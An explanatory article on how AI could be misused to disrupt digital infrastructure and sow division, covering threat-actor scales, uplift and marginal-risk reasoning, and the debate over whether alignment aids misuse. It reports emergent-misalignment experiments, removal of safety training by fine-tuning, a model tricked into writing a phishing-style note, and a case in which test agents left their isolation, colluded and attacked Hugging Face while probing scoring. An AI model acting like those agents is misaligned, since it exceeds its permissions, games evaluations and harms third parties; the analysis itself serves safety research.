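# Misuse of AI to disrupt digital infrastructure and sow division: threat scenarios and how they are assessed

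## What counts as misuse, as digital infrastructure and as sowing division?

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. Most of the systems at issue are general-purpose models, which developers train on very large collections of text, code and images. These models can answer questions, write software, imitate a voice or carry out a series of actions on a computer with little supervision. Misuse may harm a single victim, as when a swindler clones the voice of the victim's relative, but it can also affect a whole society. An attacker may use AI against the computer systems that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on, or to run covert campaigns that set groups of citizens against each other. The threat actor is the person, group or state that carries out the attack or campaign. A threat scenario describes a threat actor,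 the steps it takes against a target and the harm that results.

Researchers have treated the two dangers together since at least 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues) sorted threats into digital security (cyberattacks), physical security (drones and hijacked vehicles) and political security (surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video). It made much the same argument about all three, that AI reduces the human labour and skill an attack requires. A criminal who writes deceptive emails by hand must choose between sending a crude message to many people and a convincing one to a few, and automation removes much of the need to choose. It does the same for a propagandist who wants to address each audience in its own terms. Brundage and colleagues therefore expected familiar attacks to spread to more attackers and more targets, new attacks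 to appear that no human team could carry out, and attacks in general to become better aimed and harder to trace. They did not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

That forecast covered technology already demonstrated or plausible within five years, a window that closed in 2023. Brundage and colleagues had to reason from image recognition, synthetic faces and game-playing. Since then, single general-purpose models have come to write software, hold conversations and operate computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their cyber operations, while AI manipulation of the public was documented but not yet widespread. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also found strong evidence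 of AI use in cyberattacks and fraud.

Current classifications still group attacks on digital infrastructure with sowing division. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains. Its "malicious actors and misuse" domain has three entries: disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; and fraud and scams. All three involve a person who means harm, but a cyberattack has to work against a machine, while an influence campaign has to work on an audience. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, which limits how much cheap text can help a propagandist.

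Disrupting digital infrastructure can also sow division. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin imagines state-backed hackers releasing an adaptive virus against a rival's financial system. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money, and panic and unrest follow. Martin calls such stories speculative, and this one shows only that this is possible.

### Misuse, misalignment and accident

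Suppose the power fails in a city whose grid operator relies on an AI agent, a system that acts on its own with little oversight. If a hacker used an AI model to break into the operator's network, the blackout is a case of misuse. If the agent overloaded a transmission line because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance, the blackout is an accident. Misalignment differs from both because the AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, gives the example of a system that produces confident answers that survive human checking, even though the system has information that they are wrong.

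Shah and colleagues separate these categories by who, if anyone, is the adversary, because the remedies differ. Against a hostile user, a developer can restrict access, monitor requests and train the model to refuse. Against a misaligned model, the developer needs better supervision during training and has to treat the system as an untrusted insider. Against accidents, the developer relies mostly on ordinary testing and safety engineering. They acknowledge that the categories can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's control.

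Their definition of misuse requires the user to act against the developer's intent, so it leaves out some attacks by states. A government that trained a model to sabotage its neighbours would commit no misuse, because developer and attacker would want the same thing. The looser definition in Brundage and colleagues avoids this problem by counting as malicious use all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society.

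Martin uses "misuse" more broadly still, for any existential catastrophe that follows from human decisions about AI, including slow social decay that nobody planned. Martin reserves "accident" for cases such as a takeover by a misaligned AI. "Accident" therefore includes misalignment in Martin's usage but excludes it in the grid example. Readers comparing two estimates of "misuse risk" should first check that both cover the same thing.

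Under any of these definitions, a well-behaved model can still be dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligned AI of human-level generality would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI with intent alignment would try to do what its operator wants, even if the operator is malicious.

### Digital infrastructure and the purposes of an attack

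Bengio and colleagues define digital infrastructure as the basic services and facilities that computer-based technologies need to function: hardware, software, networks, data centres and communication systems. They define critical infrastructure separately, by its importance to society, with food, energy, transport and public administration as examples. The gravest scenarios involve systems that are both. A cloud provider rents out storage and computing power over the internet, so its failure stops the work of many customers at once. A flaw in widely used software exposes everyone who runs it. Nearly every utility and hospital now has its own computers, which an attacker can reach directly or through a cloud provider or a software flaw.

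Those computers are either information technology (IT), which handles records, email and billing, or operational technology (OT), which controls physical equipment such as pumps and switches. A water company can keep delivering water for a week without its billing system, but an intruder who reaches the pump controls may be able to stop the supply. Attacks on IT can also hurt people. A hospital that loses its patient records and scans may have to cancel operations and turn ambulances away, even if every machine on the wards still runs.

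The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a cyberattack as a malicious attempt to gain access to a computer system, network or device. The definition doesn't specify the attacker's purpose, which determines what kind of harm follows. Thieves want money or data they can sell. Spies copy information and try to stay unnoticed, sometimes for years. Disruption means stopping a system from working or damaging what it controls. Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, fits more than one category, because criminals who care only about profit end up closing a hospital or a pipeline.

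The early stages of an intrusion are much the same whatever its purpose. The attacker chooses a target, finds a weakness, gets in and maintains access. Access gained for espionage can therefore be used for sabotage later, and a defender who discovers the intrusion may be unable to tell which the attacker intended. A rise in AI-assisted intrusions also does not necessarily mean a rise in disruptions, and readers can infer little from a report of stolen data about whether the same attackers could have turned off the power.

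### Influence operations and the aims behind them

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shape what a public believes, feels or does. Coordination sets it apart from one person's angry posts, and concealment, through false identities or hidden sponsors, sets it apart from an election speech or an advertisement. Lying is common but not essential, since an operation can circulate accurate stories under the names of invented people. Bengio and colleagues accordingly distinguish deception, which induces false beliefs, from manipulation, which changes someone's beliefs or behaviour without that person's full awareness. They use "persuasion" more broadly for changing beliefs through communication, including honest argument.

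"Sowing division" describes only some of what such operations try to do. In a town arguing about whether to close its coal plant, an operation that aims to change opinion publishes material for one side and succeeds if more residents come to favour that side. An operation that aims to deepen hostility can run accounts on both sides that insult each other, and it can succeed by making residents more hostile to their neighbours even if nobody changes their mind about the plant. A campaign to erode trust in all sources can also work without taking a side. It floods the town with incompatible stories, forged documents and false claims that genuine documents are fake until residents stop believing the newspaper, the council and the campaigners, and the result may look like apathy rather than anger.

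These aims require different measurements, and researchers have mostly made only one of them. Bengio and colleagues tabulate seven experiments on the manipulative abilities of AI, which recorded changes in belief or agreement and, in one case, how often the AI caused people to make errors. None of these outcomes measures hostility between groups or trust in accurate sources. A model that shifts opinions on a policy by ten percentage points may or may not be good at increasing hostility between groups.

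Social division is also hard to attribute to misuse. Slattery and colleagues classify the loss of a shared reality and the weakening of social cohesion under misinformation, not under malicious actors. They describe highly personalised AI-generated falsehoods that leave people seeing only what matches their existing beliefs, which can happen without a campaign. Growing polarisation is therefore weak evidence that anyone is running an operation, let alone that AI made it effective.

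### The strength of the attacker

A scenario also has to specify how capable the attacker is. One scale for this comes from RAND, an American research organisation, where Sella Nevo and colleagues devised it for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect AI models from theft. It has five levels of operational capacity, abbreviated OC. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reproduce the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*:

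| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Resources at the start | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority work |
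| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several relevant professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
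| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few highest priorities of the most capable states |

The scale grades operations rather than the people who run them. An experienced hacker who launches the same crude attack against thousands of addresses is working at OC1, and a major intelligence service does most of its work well below OC5. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it.

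Nevo and colleagues admit that they have combined several different things (money, expertise, staff, prior access, infrastructure) into one dimension. This works awkwardly at OC3, where they group a disgruntled employee who has a password with an international criminal syndicate, on the ground that robust defence against either requires a comparable investment. The experts they consulted also agreed much more about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 can do than about OC4 and OC5, which is unsurprising because many state operations never become public. Because the scale measures the capacity to steal a model, it fits other attacks only roughly. Sabotaging a water plant requires people who understand how such plants work. For an influence operation, budgets and staff numbers are still relevant, but skill at breaking into networks may matter very little.

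### Uplift and marginal risk

AI would change this if it let an actor at one level do what previously took the resources of the next. Such a gain is called uplift, meaning how much better, faster or more often an actor succeeds with an AI system than without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides uplift into efficacy uplift (a greater chance that an attack works), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better defended victims).

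An invented example shows how these combine. A gang without AI attempts 20 break-ins a year, each with a 5% chance of success, and a successful one costs the victim $200,000. The expected yearly loss is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the loss per success:

20 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $200,000.

An AI model that doubles the number of attempts to 40 a year raises the expected annual loss to $400,000. If a newer model allows the same 40 attempts but raises the chance of success to 7.5%, the expected result is three successes and a loss of $600,000 a year. If the newer model also let attackers reach victims with twice as much to lose, the expected loss would be $1.2 million.

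Marginal risk is the part of that loss that would not occur without a given AI system. The amount depends on the baseline. Leaving aside the richer victims, the newer model adds $400,000 a year compared with a gang that has no AI, but only $200,000 compared with a gang that already had the older model. The amount also depends on defence. If the victims use the newer model to repair their own systems, and this lowers the gang's chance of success back to 5%, the newer model's marginal risk over the older one falls to zero.

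*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turns this reasoning into a procedure for models that anyone can download. An analyst states the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without such models, looks for evidence of marginal risk (the risk the models add), assesses how easily new defences could meet it, and sets out the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The paper applied these steps to seven published analyses of misuse and found no evidence of marginal risk in either the one on cybersecurity or the one on disinformation. The paper notes that this does not make the analyses wrong, but on their own they had not shown that open models made matters worse.

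Either choice of baseline can mislead. In the example, the loss rises by $200,000 from no AI to the older model, and by another $200,000 from the older model to the newer one. A developer who compares each release only with its predecessor will never report a large increase, even though the loss has tripled. A critic who compares each release with a world without AI will attribute to the newest model harm that older models already made possible. A developer that sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it commits to stronger safeguards or other action, has to choose one of these comparisons or publish both.

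## Why is misuse described as an AI aligned with the wrong people?

AI developers usually present alignment as the way to make their systems safe. A perfectly intent-aligned agent, however, would also try to help a criminal who used it to shut down a port's computers. Several philosophers have built an argument on this point, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An intent-aligned AI system tries to do what its operator wants, whatever that is.
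2. Some people who want to cause harm will become operators of such systems.
3. A system that dependably pursues its operator's aims makes harmful plans easier to carry out than a system that pursues them erratically.
4. Better intent alignment therefore raises the risk of misuse, if nothing else changes.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung credit this step to the philosopher Simon Friederich, who concluded that anyone with a near-monopoly on very capable aligned AI might hold more power than any present technology gives.

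Premise 2 requires fewer malicious people than it seems to, because the "wrong people" may have no wish to harm anyone. *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (Yum, 2024) lists rogue states, terrorists and criminal organisations, but also mischievous teenagers, people who give reckless orders while drunk, and a well-meaning volunteer who builds an AI system for a political party without realising that malicious people run it.

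For attacks on infrastructure, Premise 3 matters most. An intrusion into a power company can take weeks, and an agent that loses track of the objective or falsely reports success would be little help to the attacker. Propagandists also need consistency. Yum imagines someone who wants the public to hold a particular false belief and needs thousands or even millions of fake news articles that all promote it.

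Yum criticises a proposal to make alignment easier by using language agents, which have a language model at their core and keep their goals and plans in ordinary sentences. An operator can state a goal in plain words and read the agent's plan. Yum accepts that this would help with alignment, but argues that it would also help malicious operators, especially those who cannot program. Even a powerful organisation might gain, because it could check the agent's plan before risking a dangerous project. Yum adds that people may attempt such projects merely because they believe alignment has become easy. Agents that take instructions in plain language are now ordinary commercial products, so the ease of use that worried Yum in 2024 already exists.

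### Takeover or misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain why leaving AI systems unaligned would not solve the problem. They present a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a future AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a misaligned AGI would have a reason to acquire them and might take control from humanity. An aligned AGI would give the same abilities to its operators, who could use them to subjugate everyone else.

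Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think both dangers are serious but deny that one or the other must follow. They define an aligned system as one that pursues the goals of some group A. Members of A can use the system against anyone outside the group, which is almost everyone if A is the board of one company. But if A includes every being whose interests count morally, there is nobody outside it, and the argument from the definition of alignment fails.

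Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power, but not controllable enough for an operator to carry out a long criminal plan. A half-aligned system could also remain a takeover risk yet obey well enough for one catastrophic attack. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment static if the system's goals match only the operator's current goals, and dynamic if they continue to match when the operator's goals change. A saboteur who has to revise a plan after defenders discover the intrusion would need dynamic alignment.

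They conclude that the two risks trade off against each other, and that researchers must study this tradeoff empirically for each technique. Their argument concerns AGI, but they suggest that the same tradeoff might exist for current systems, with less at stake on both sides.

Yum goes further and judges that easier alignment through language agents would probably do more harm than good, because some harms are irreversible, malicious users skip the approvals that delay beneficial products, and causing damage is generally easier than sustaining a benefit. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who had proposed the language-agent strategy with Simon Goldstein, disputes this in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*. Kirk-Giannini points out that many of the outcomes on Yum's list, from surveillance to better cancer detection, would follow from more capable AI even if no one solved alignment. The right comparison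 is therefore with a world in which AI research continues without the alignment strategy. This applies marginal-risk reasoning to a safety technique instead of a model.

Kirk-Giannini also objects that Yum's list omits the catastrophes that alignment would prevent. This matters because a technique that makes misuse more likely can still lower the total risk. Nobody has measured the actual probabilities, but suppose that without the technique the chance of a takeover is 10% and the chance of catastrophic misuse is 2%, and that the two would be equally bad and cannot both happen. If the technique cuts the chance of a takeover to 4% and raises the chance of misuse to 5%, the total risk falls from 12% to 9%. If it instead raises the chance of misuse to 10%, the total rises to 14%.

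Yum responds that misalignment often has harmless results. Translation software has mangled names, and a program meant to write Christmas carols has produced nonsense, whereas a system aligned with destructive aims would almost always be dangerous. Kirk-Giannini replies that these are failures of simple systems. People who fear misalignment are worried about advanced agents that competently pursue unintended goals, and the failures of simple systems are not evidence about those agents. Kirk-Giannini's argument is stronger on this point, but it does not show that the benefits of alignment outweigh the misuse it enables.

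### What alignment techniques offer an attacker

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the methods that developers already use. The most familiar is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, then uses its scores to adjust the first. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model, rather than people, provides the feedback. Developers generally use both methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless.

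A helpful and honest model is useful to an attacker, who needs relevant and correct answers. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that it fully compensates. They argue that a model without enough training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to refuse anything. The same training methods can also be used for aims other than the developer's. They quote the researchers who introduced constitutional AI, who admitted that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

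In representation engineering, researchers identify the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen them to make the model's answers more honest. The same technique can also make the answers less honest. It requires access to the inside of the model, so at present only designers, thieves who have stolen a model and users of open-weight models can apply it. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's view, how much a technique adds to misuse risk depends largely on who has the access needed to use it. A technique that only a developer's staff can apply is very useful to a corrupt insider but of no direct use to a criminal with an ordinary account.

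Corrigibility, another common aim of safety research, means that people can correct a system after building it. A developer who finds a dangerous goal in a corrigible system can replace that goal, but anyone else who gains control of the system can also replace its goals, possibly with worse ones.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find research on robustness to be the most promising exception. This research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Robustness does not give anyone finer control over the model's goals, so it has no obvious benefit for an attacker, but it could make badly chosen goals harder to correct. They also favour measures outside the model, such as third-party risk assessments and customer identity checks, because these can reduce one risk without increasing the other.

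Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a strong case about helpfulness. A model that has had only its initial training tends to continue text instead of following instructions, which makes it awkward to use for any purpose. Their claim about the net effect is weaker. They reason from how the techniques work and from research on how users defeat safeguards, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative". They report no experiment that tests the claim directly by giving comparable groups of attackers more and less aligned versions of the same model and comparing how often they succeed.

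### Can a model refuse the wrong people?

The best reply to the four-step argument is that alignment is not the same as obedience. Companies do not train their commercial models to satisfy every request, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that such models refuse some requests even from their own designers. A model aligned with broader values would consider a hospital's patients as well as the gang that wants to lock the hospital's files. Premise 1 does not describe such a model, and better alignment would lead it to help fewer attackers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung even expect that an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed.

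This reply is correct but incomplete, because good values are not enough if the user lies. Yum recounts how an early version of ChatGPT refused a journalist's request for a phishing email, a message that tricks its recipient into a harmful action. It then wrote a convincing technical-support note that urged the journalist's editor to install an update. A real technician might want the same note, so a model can have good values and still not know whether it is helping a technician or a swindler.

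A developer could make the model refuse every request of this kind, but honest technicians would have to go elsewhere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that companies have a financial incentive to satisfy users, even if doing so somewhat weakens their defences against misuse. Refusal therefore works best where few honest people would make the request. Where attackers and defenders ask for the same things, as they often do in computer security, a developer has to rely more on checking who its customers are and monitoring what they do over time.

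With an open-weight model, the developer cannot do either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite evidence that a tiny amount of cheap additional training can overwrite the behaviour that safety training produced. Anyone who can download the model can therefore act as its designer and choose a new target for its alignment. Such an attacker no longer has to deceive the model, but usually gives up some capability, because open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones. Someone who stole a closed model would avoid that loss. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not conclude that developers should keep every model closed. Open models help independent researchers study safety, and restricting powerful AI to a few organisations concentrates the power that makes the worst misuse possible.

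Relying on good values may have a further problem. In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, West and Aydin argue that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for an adversary to realign it with opposing ones. A model cannot learn what counts as good behaviour without also learning what counts as bad. Alignment training sharpens that distinction and separates it from everything else the model has learned, so an adversary may be able to reverse the model's behaviour on this distinction alone and leave its other abilities intact. If the model distinguished good from bad less clearly, the same attempt would be less precise and might spoil the model's usefulness.

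The paradox differs from the tradeoff that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe. They worry mainly that alignment makes a model controllable, while West and Aydin think that even a model with excellent values could be vulnerable because those values are so clearly defined. West and Aydin support this with sketches of possible attacks and earlier theoretical and experimental work, and they call for more systematic study. They do not show that better-aligned models have suffered more successful attacks overall. A clear sense of good and bad should also help a model recognise harmful requests, and the column does not measure whether this benefit outweighs the added vulnerability.

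### Emergent misalignment and the obedient tool

Both the argument and the reply assume that whoever trains a model gets roughly the behaviour they trained for. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on something harmful produces broadly harmful behaviour, give reason to doubt this. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant answered a user's request for help with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and offered dangerous advice to people who had asked for ordinary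 help. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

A saboteur who trains a model to plant hidden flaws may end up with a model that also deceives its own operator. Models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests, so this kind of retraining did not make them generally compliant.

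The control experiments are less reassuring. Betley and colleagues also tested models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Those models complied with such requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the training examples matters more than the code itself. An assistant that supplies flawed code on request is following instructions rather than maliciously harming its user in secret. An attacker would want that kind of obedience, and the experiments indicate that training can produce it without broad misalignment.

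Emergent misalignment does not require alignment training. When Betley and colleagues repeated their experiment on a base model, which had no alignment training, it also gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code. This counts against treating emergent misalignment as proof of West and Aydin's paradox, in which alignment training creates a sense of good and bad that later training reverses. Alignment training might still influence how easily a model changes.

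Misalignment can also spread from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. Even after they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, training another model on the remaining sequences could make that model misaligned too. A group that builds an attack tool from another model's output could therefore acquire faults that it didn't choose and would struggle to find by inspecting the data. None of these experiments tested whether such faults would spoil an attack, and a model that misbehaves on a fifth of selected questions might still be useful for much of the work.

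### An accomplice, a dupe and a runaway test

The description "aligned with the wrong people" fits some cases of misuse better than others. It fits best when a ransomware gang takes an open-weight model, removes its refusals and tells it plainly to attack a hospital. The model does what the gang wants, so making it more dependable would make the attack worse. A developer therefore cannot test for this danger by checking only whether a model follows instructions.

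The description fits less well when the attacker lies, as in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which the attackers posed as security professionals doing defensive tests. A deceived model may be trying to do what a legitimate operator would want. It follows the attacker's instructions without adopting the attacker's purpose, and it might refuse if that purpose became clear. Better information about the user and attention to the pattern of requests would help more than further training in good values, which would make little difference here.

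The description does not fit the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on 11–13 July 2026. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its own agents, which were taking part in a test of their hacking ability, had probably carried out the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring worked.

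No malicious user directed these agents, and OpenAI had not wanted them to attack Hugging Face. By the definitions used here, the case is misalignment, with an accidental element because the isolation failed. It is also an example of the competent pursuit of unintended goals that Kirk-Giannini had in mind. Much of Hugging Face's defence would have been the same against a criminal gang. But to prevent the attack, OpenAI needed agents with better goals or a test environment they could not leave, because there was no malicious user whose account it could ban.

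Classifying an attack this way leaves out much of what determines the damage. A model that follows every instruction is little help to an attacker if it cannot find a weakness in the target's software, and even a highly capable model may achieve nothing against a well-defended network.

### When the operator is a government

Calling some operators "the wrong people" also requires a standard for judging them, and the concept of intent alignment does not supply one. Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI agent to disable an enemy country's electricity supply in wartime. The operators have legal authority at home and may sincerely believe they are defending their citizens, but the agent does not pursue the goals of the people who lose their heating. If the ministry also runs covert accounts to turn its own citizens against the opposition, the agent does not pursue the goals of some of the people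 the ministry is supposed to represent either.

Yum notes that states may build harmful systems without malice, because they feel a need for security. A rival may then respond in kind, and each government will regard the other as the threat actor. An analyst can still call both states' attacks harmful, but has to base that judgment on the laws of war, the rights of the people affected or some other standard, not on whether the AI system did what its operator wanted.

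The reply that a well-aligned model can refuse is also weaker when a government is the one misusing it. A state may train its own model without such refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a malevolent government could instead coerce a company's designers into changing a model that was originally safe. They therefore recommend that safety evaluations routinely examine misuse by designers and by people who steal the model, as well as by ordinary users.

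## How could AI help someone disrupt digital infrastructure?

An attacker whose AI model follows instructions still has to get into a particular network and cause harm there. AI could increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success or the damage from each success without changing attackers' aims. According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work.

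Large disruptions were possible long before capable AI models existed. Five well-known cases, one of them an accident, give a sense of scale:

| Event | What happened | Reach | Duration or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | Intruders switched off power at regional electricity companies | About 225,000 customers | Up to about six hours |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2016 | Malicious software cut power from a transmission substation | Part of Kyiv | About an hour |
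| NotPetya, June 2017 | Destructive software aimed at Ukraine spread to other countries | Several countries | About $10 billion |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | An extortion attack led the operator to close a major US fuel pipeline | Much of the US East Coast | About five days; ransom of about $4.4 million |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A security company sent out a faulty update | About 8.5 million devices | More than 1,500 cancelled flights a day for three days; over $5 billion |

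The NotPetya estimate comes from Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times analysis. The Dispatch's *Software Update Glitch Disrupts Air Travel and Other Industries* gives the numbers of devices and flights affected by the CrowdStrike outage. The $5 billion figure, from Blaze Media's *Tech meltdown*, is one insurer's estimate of direct losses at only the 500 largest American companies, so it isn't comparable with the NotPetya figure. Still, the most expensive events spread through ordinary office computers, while the two attacks that switched off electricity ended within hours.

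### Extortion against a hospital or firm

Suppose a criminal gang wants money and chooses a group of hospitals that can pay. It gets into their network and widens its access until it reaches the patient records and the backups. It copies the data the hospitals least want published, locks the files and demands payment. This disrupts patient care until technicians restore the systems.

The harm can extend well beyond the computers the gang locks. Attackers reached Colonial Pipeline's business systems, and the company closed the pipeline itself as a precaution. Drivers then rushed to buy petrol because they feared a shortage.

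Extortion was growing quickly before AI tools became common. Charl van der Walt's team at the security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 incidents in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, according to Adevărul, while the number of active groups rose from 33 to 114. Incidents per group rose from about 45 to about 62 a year, so most of the growth came from additional groups. The team found about 7,500 incidents in the first nine months of 2026, a pace about 40% above that of 2025. Van der Walt says that not all of these involved AI, and that none of the incidents his team analysed was a fully automated AI attack. The counts don't measure how much of the increase AI caused.

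AI could increase both the number of gangs and the number of attempts. In its assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC thought it highly likely that AI tools would enable a wider range of state and non-state actors to break into networks. A model can also write convincing messages to employees in any language and search stolen files for the most damaging ones. The ability to discover unknown software flaws may matter less to such gangs. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who helped stop a worldwide malware outbreak in 2017, points out that criminals rarely pay for sophisticated methods when they can get in by tricking someone into revealing a password.

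The later stages are harder for AI to improve. The gang has to reach the backups before anyone notices the intrusion, and a hospital that keeps a tested copy of its records offline can refuse to pay. Refusing denies the gang its profit but does not prevent the disruption, because restoring hundreds of machines still takes days.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC considers criminals highly likely to use AI-powered malicious software against British power stations, airports or hospitals by 2028. A single attack that disrupted no services would fulfil this forecast, so the forecast gives little indication of how much damage to expect.

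### From a utility's offices to its controls

Attacking a power company's operational technology takes more preparation. Hackers linked to Russian military intelligence carried out the two Ukrainian attacks. Such a team first enters the office network and looks for a connection to the control systems. It then must study the plant, because a command that cuts power at one substation may do nothing at another. Next it needs a way to send commands that operators cannot quickly reverse, and it may wait months for the right political moment to send them. The harm ranges from a short blackout to wrecked equipment and injured workers.

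The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 completed all these stages, but engineers still restored power the same day, partly by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. In 2017, hackers associated with Russia targeted the safety systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They might have caused a major accident, but their software unexpectedly shut the plant down.

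Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks AI will weaken the main obstacle, the need for specialised knowledge. Models can help an attacker analyse equipment manuals and study a facility's weaknesses. Lee also expects the groups behind earlier attacks to feed what they have learned into models and attack on a larger scale. He believes criminals and middlemen can now obtain abilities that once belonged to intelligence services and armies, and calls it a safe assessment that attacks on operational technology will kill people. His claims call for some caution because his company sells protection against these attacks.

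If Lee is right, AI would increase the number of capable attackers and their chance of success. It would increase the number of attempts less, because each plant needs its own preparation. Manuals describe equipment as the manufacturer delivered it, but engineers at a working plant replace parts, change limits and install workarounds over decades. A model could explain the plant's own drawings in an afternoon, but an attacker would have to steal them first, and every further search inside the network gives defenders another chance to notice.

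Even complete drawings do not guarantee a physical effect. An attacker can test on any spare computer a program that locks files, but few attackers have access to a refinery where they can test an attack. The Saudi attackers reached the safety systems but failed to predict what their software would do there.

### Corrupting software that many organisations use

An attacker can also reach many organisations through a single supplier. A state-backed team or a patient criminal group picks a program that thousands of customers install. It gains the ability to change the program by breaking into the supplier or winning the trust of the volunteers who maintain it, then hides a harmful function in an update. Once customers install the update, the attacker can spy on a few of them or disable them all. NotPetya reached its first victims through an update to Ukrainian accounting software.

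CrowdStrike's accident shows how much disruption one bad update can cause. The American company makes software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion, and on 19 July 2024 it sent out an update with a coding error that crashed Windows. It issued a correction 79 minutes later, but the correction could not reach computers that had crashed and could not restart properly, so technicians had to repair many machines one at a time.

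The pace of updates was part of the problem. Federal News Network's *Effective EDR* (2024) explains that Microsoft had certified the core of CrowdStrike's program, but the regular updates that help it recognise new threats come out too often for anyone to certify each one. Customers rely on the supplier to test them. An attacker who took over such an update channel could reach customers just as quickly and would presumably try to make recovery harder than it was after CrowdStrike's accident, so an attack could do more damage than the accident did.

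AI could increase the number of attempts, because one team could examine many suppliers at once or pose as several helpful volunteer programmers. It could also make reviewers more likely to mistake a harmful change for routine maintenance. It would probably add little to the damage from a successful attack, which depends mostly on how many customers the supplier has and how much control its program has over their machines.

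The supplier's own staff may still catch the change. If they send each update to a small group of customers first, they should notice a destructive one before it reaches the rest, though they could miss a function that stays dormant for weeks. Variety among customers' systems also limits the damage. The CrowdStrike update, for example, did not crash Apple or Linux computers.

### Attacking many weak targets at once

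Some attackers look for a weakness that thousands of organisations share, automate the break-in and do damage wherever it works, rather than choosing victims carefully. They can run the attempts from their own machines or release a program that copies itself from each victim to the next. Self-copying programs spread faster, but their makers soon lose control of them. One such program, WannaCry, which officials attributed to North Korea, infected computers in more than 150 countries in May 2017, including those of hospitals, banks and factories, and another, NotPetya, followed a month later.

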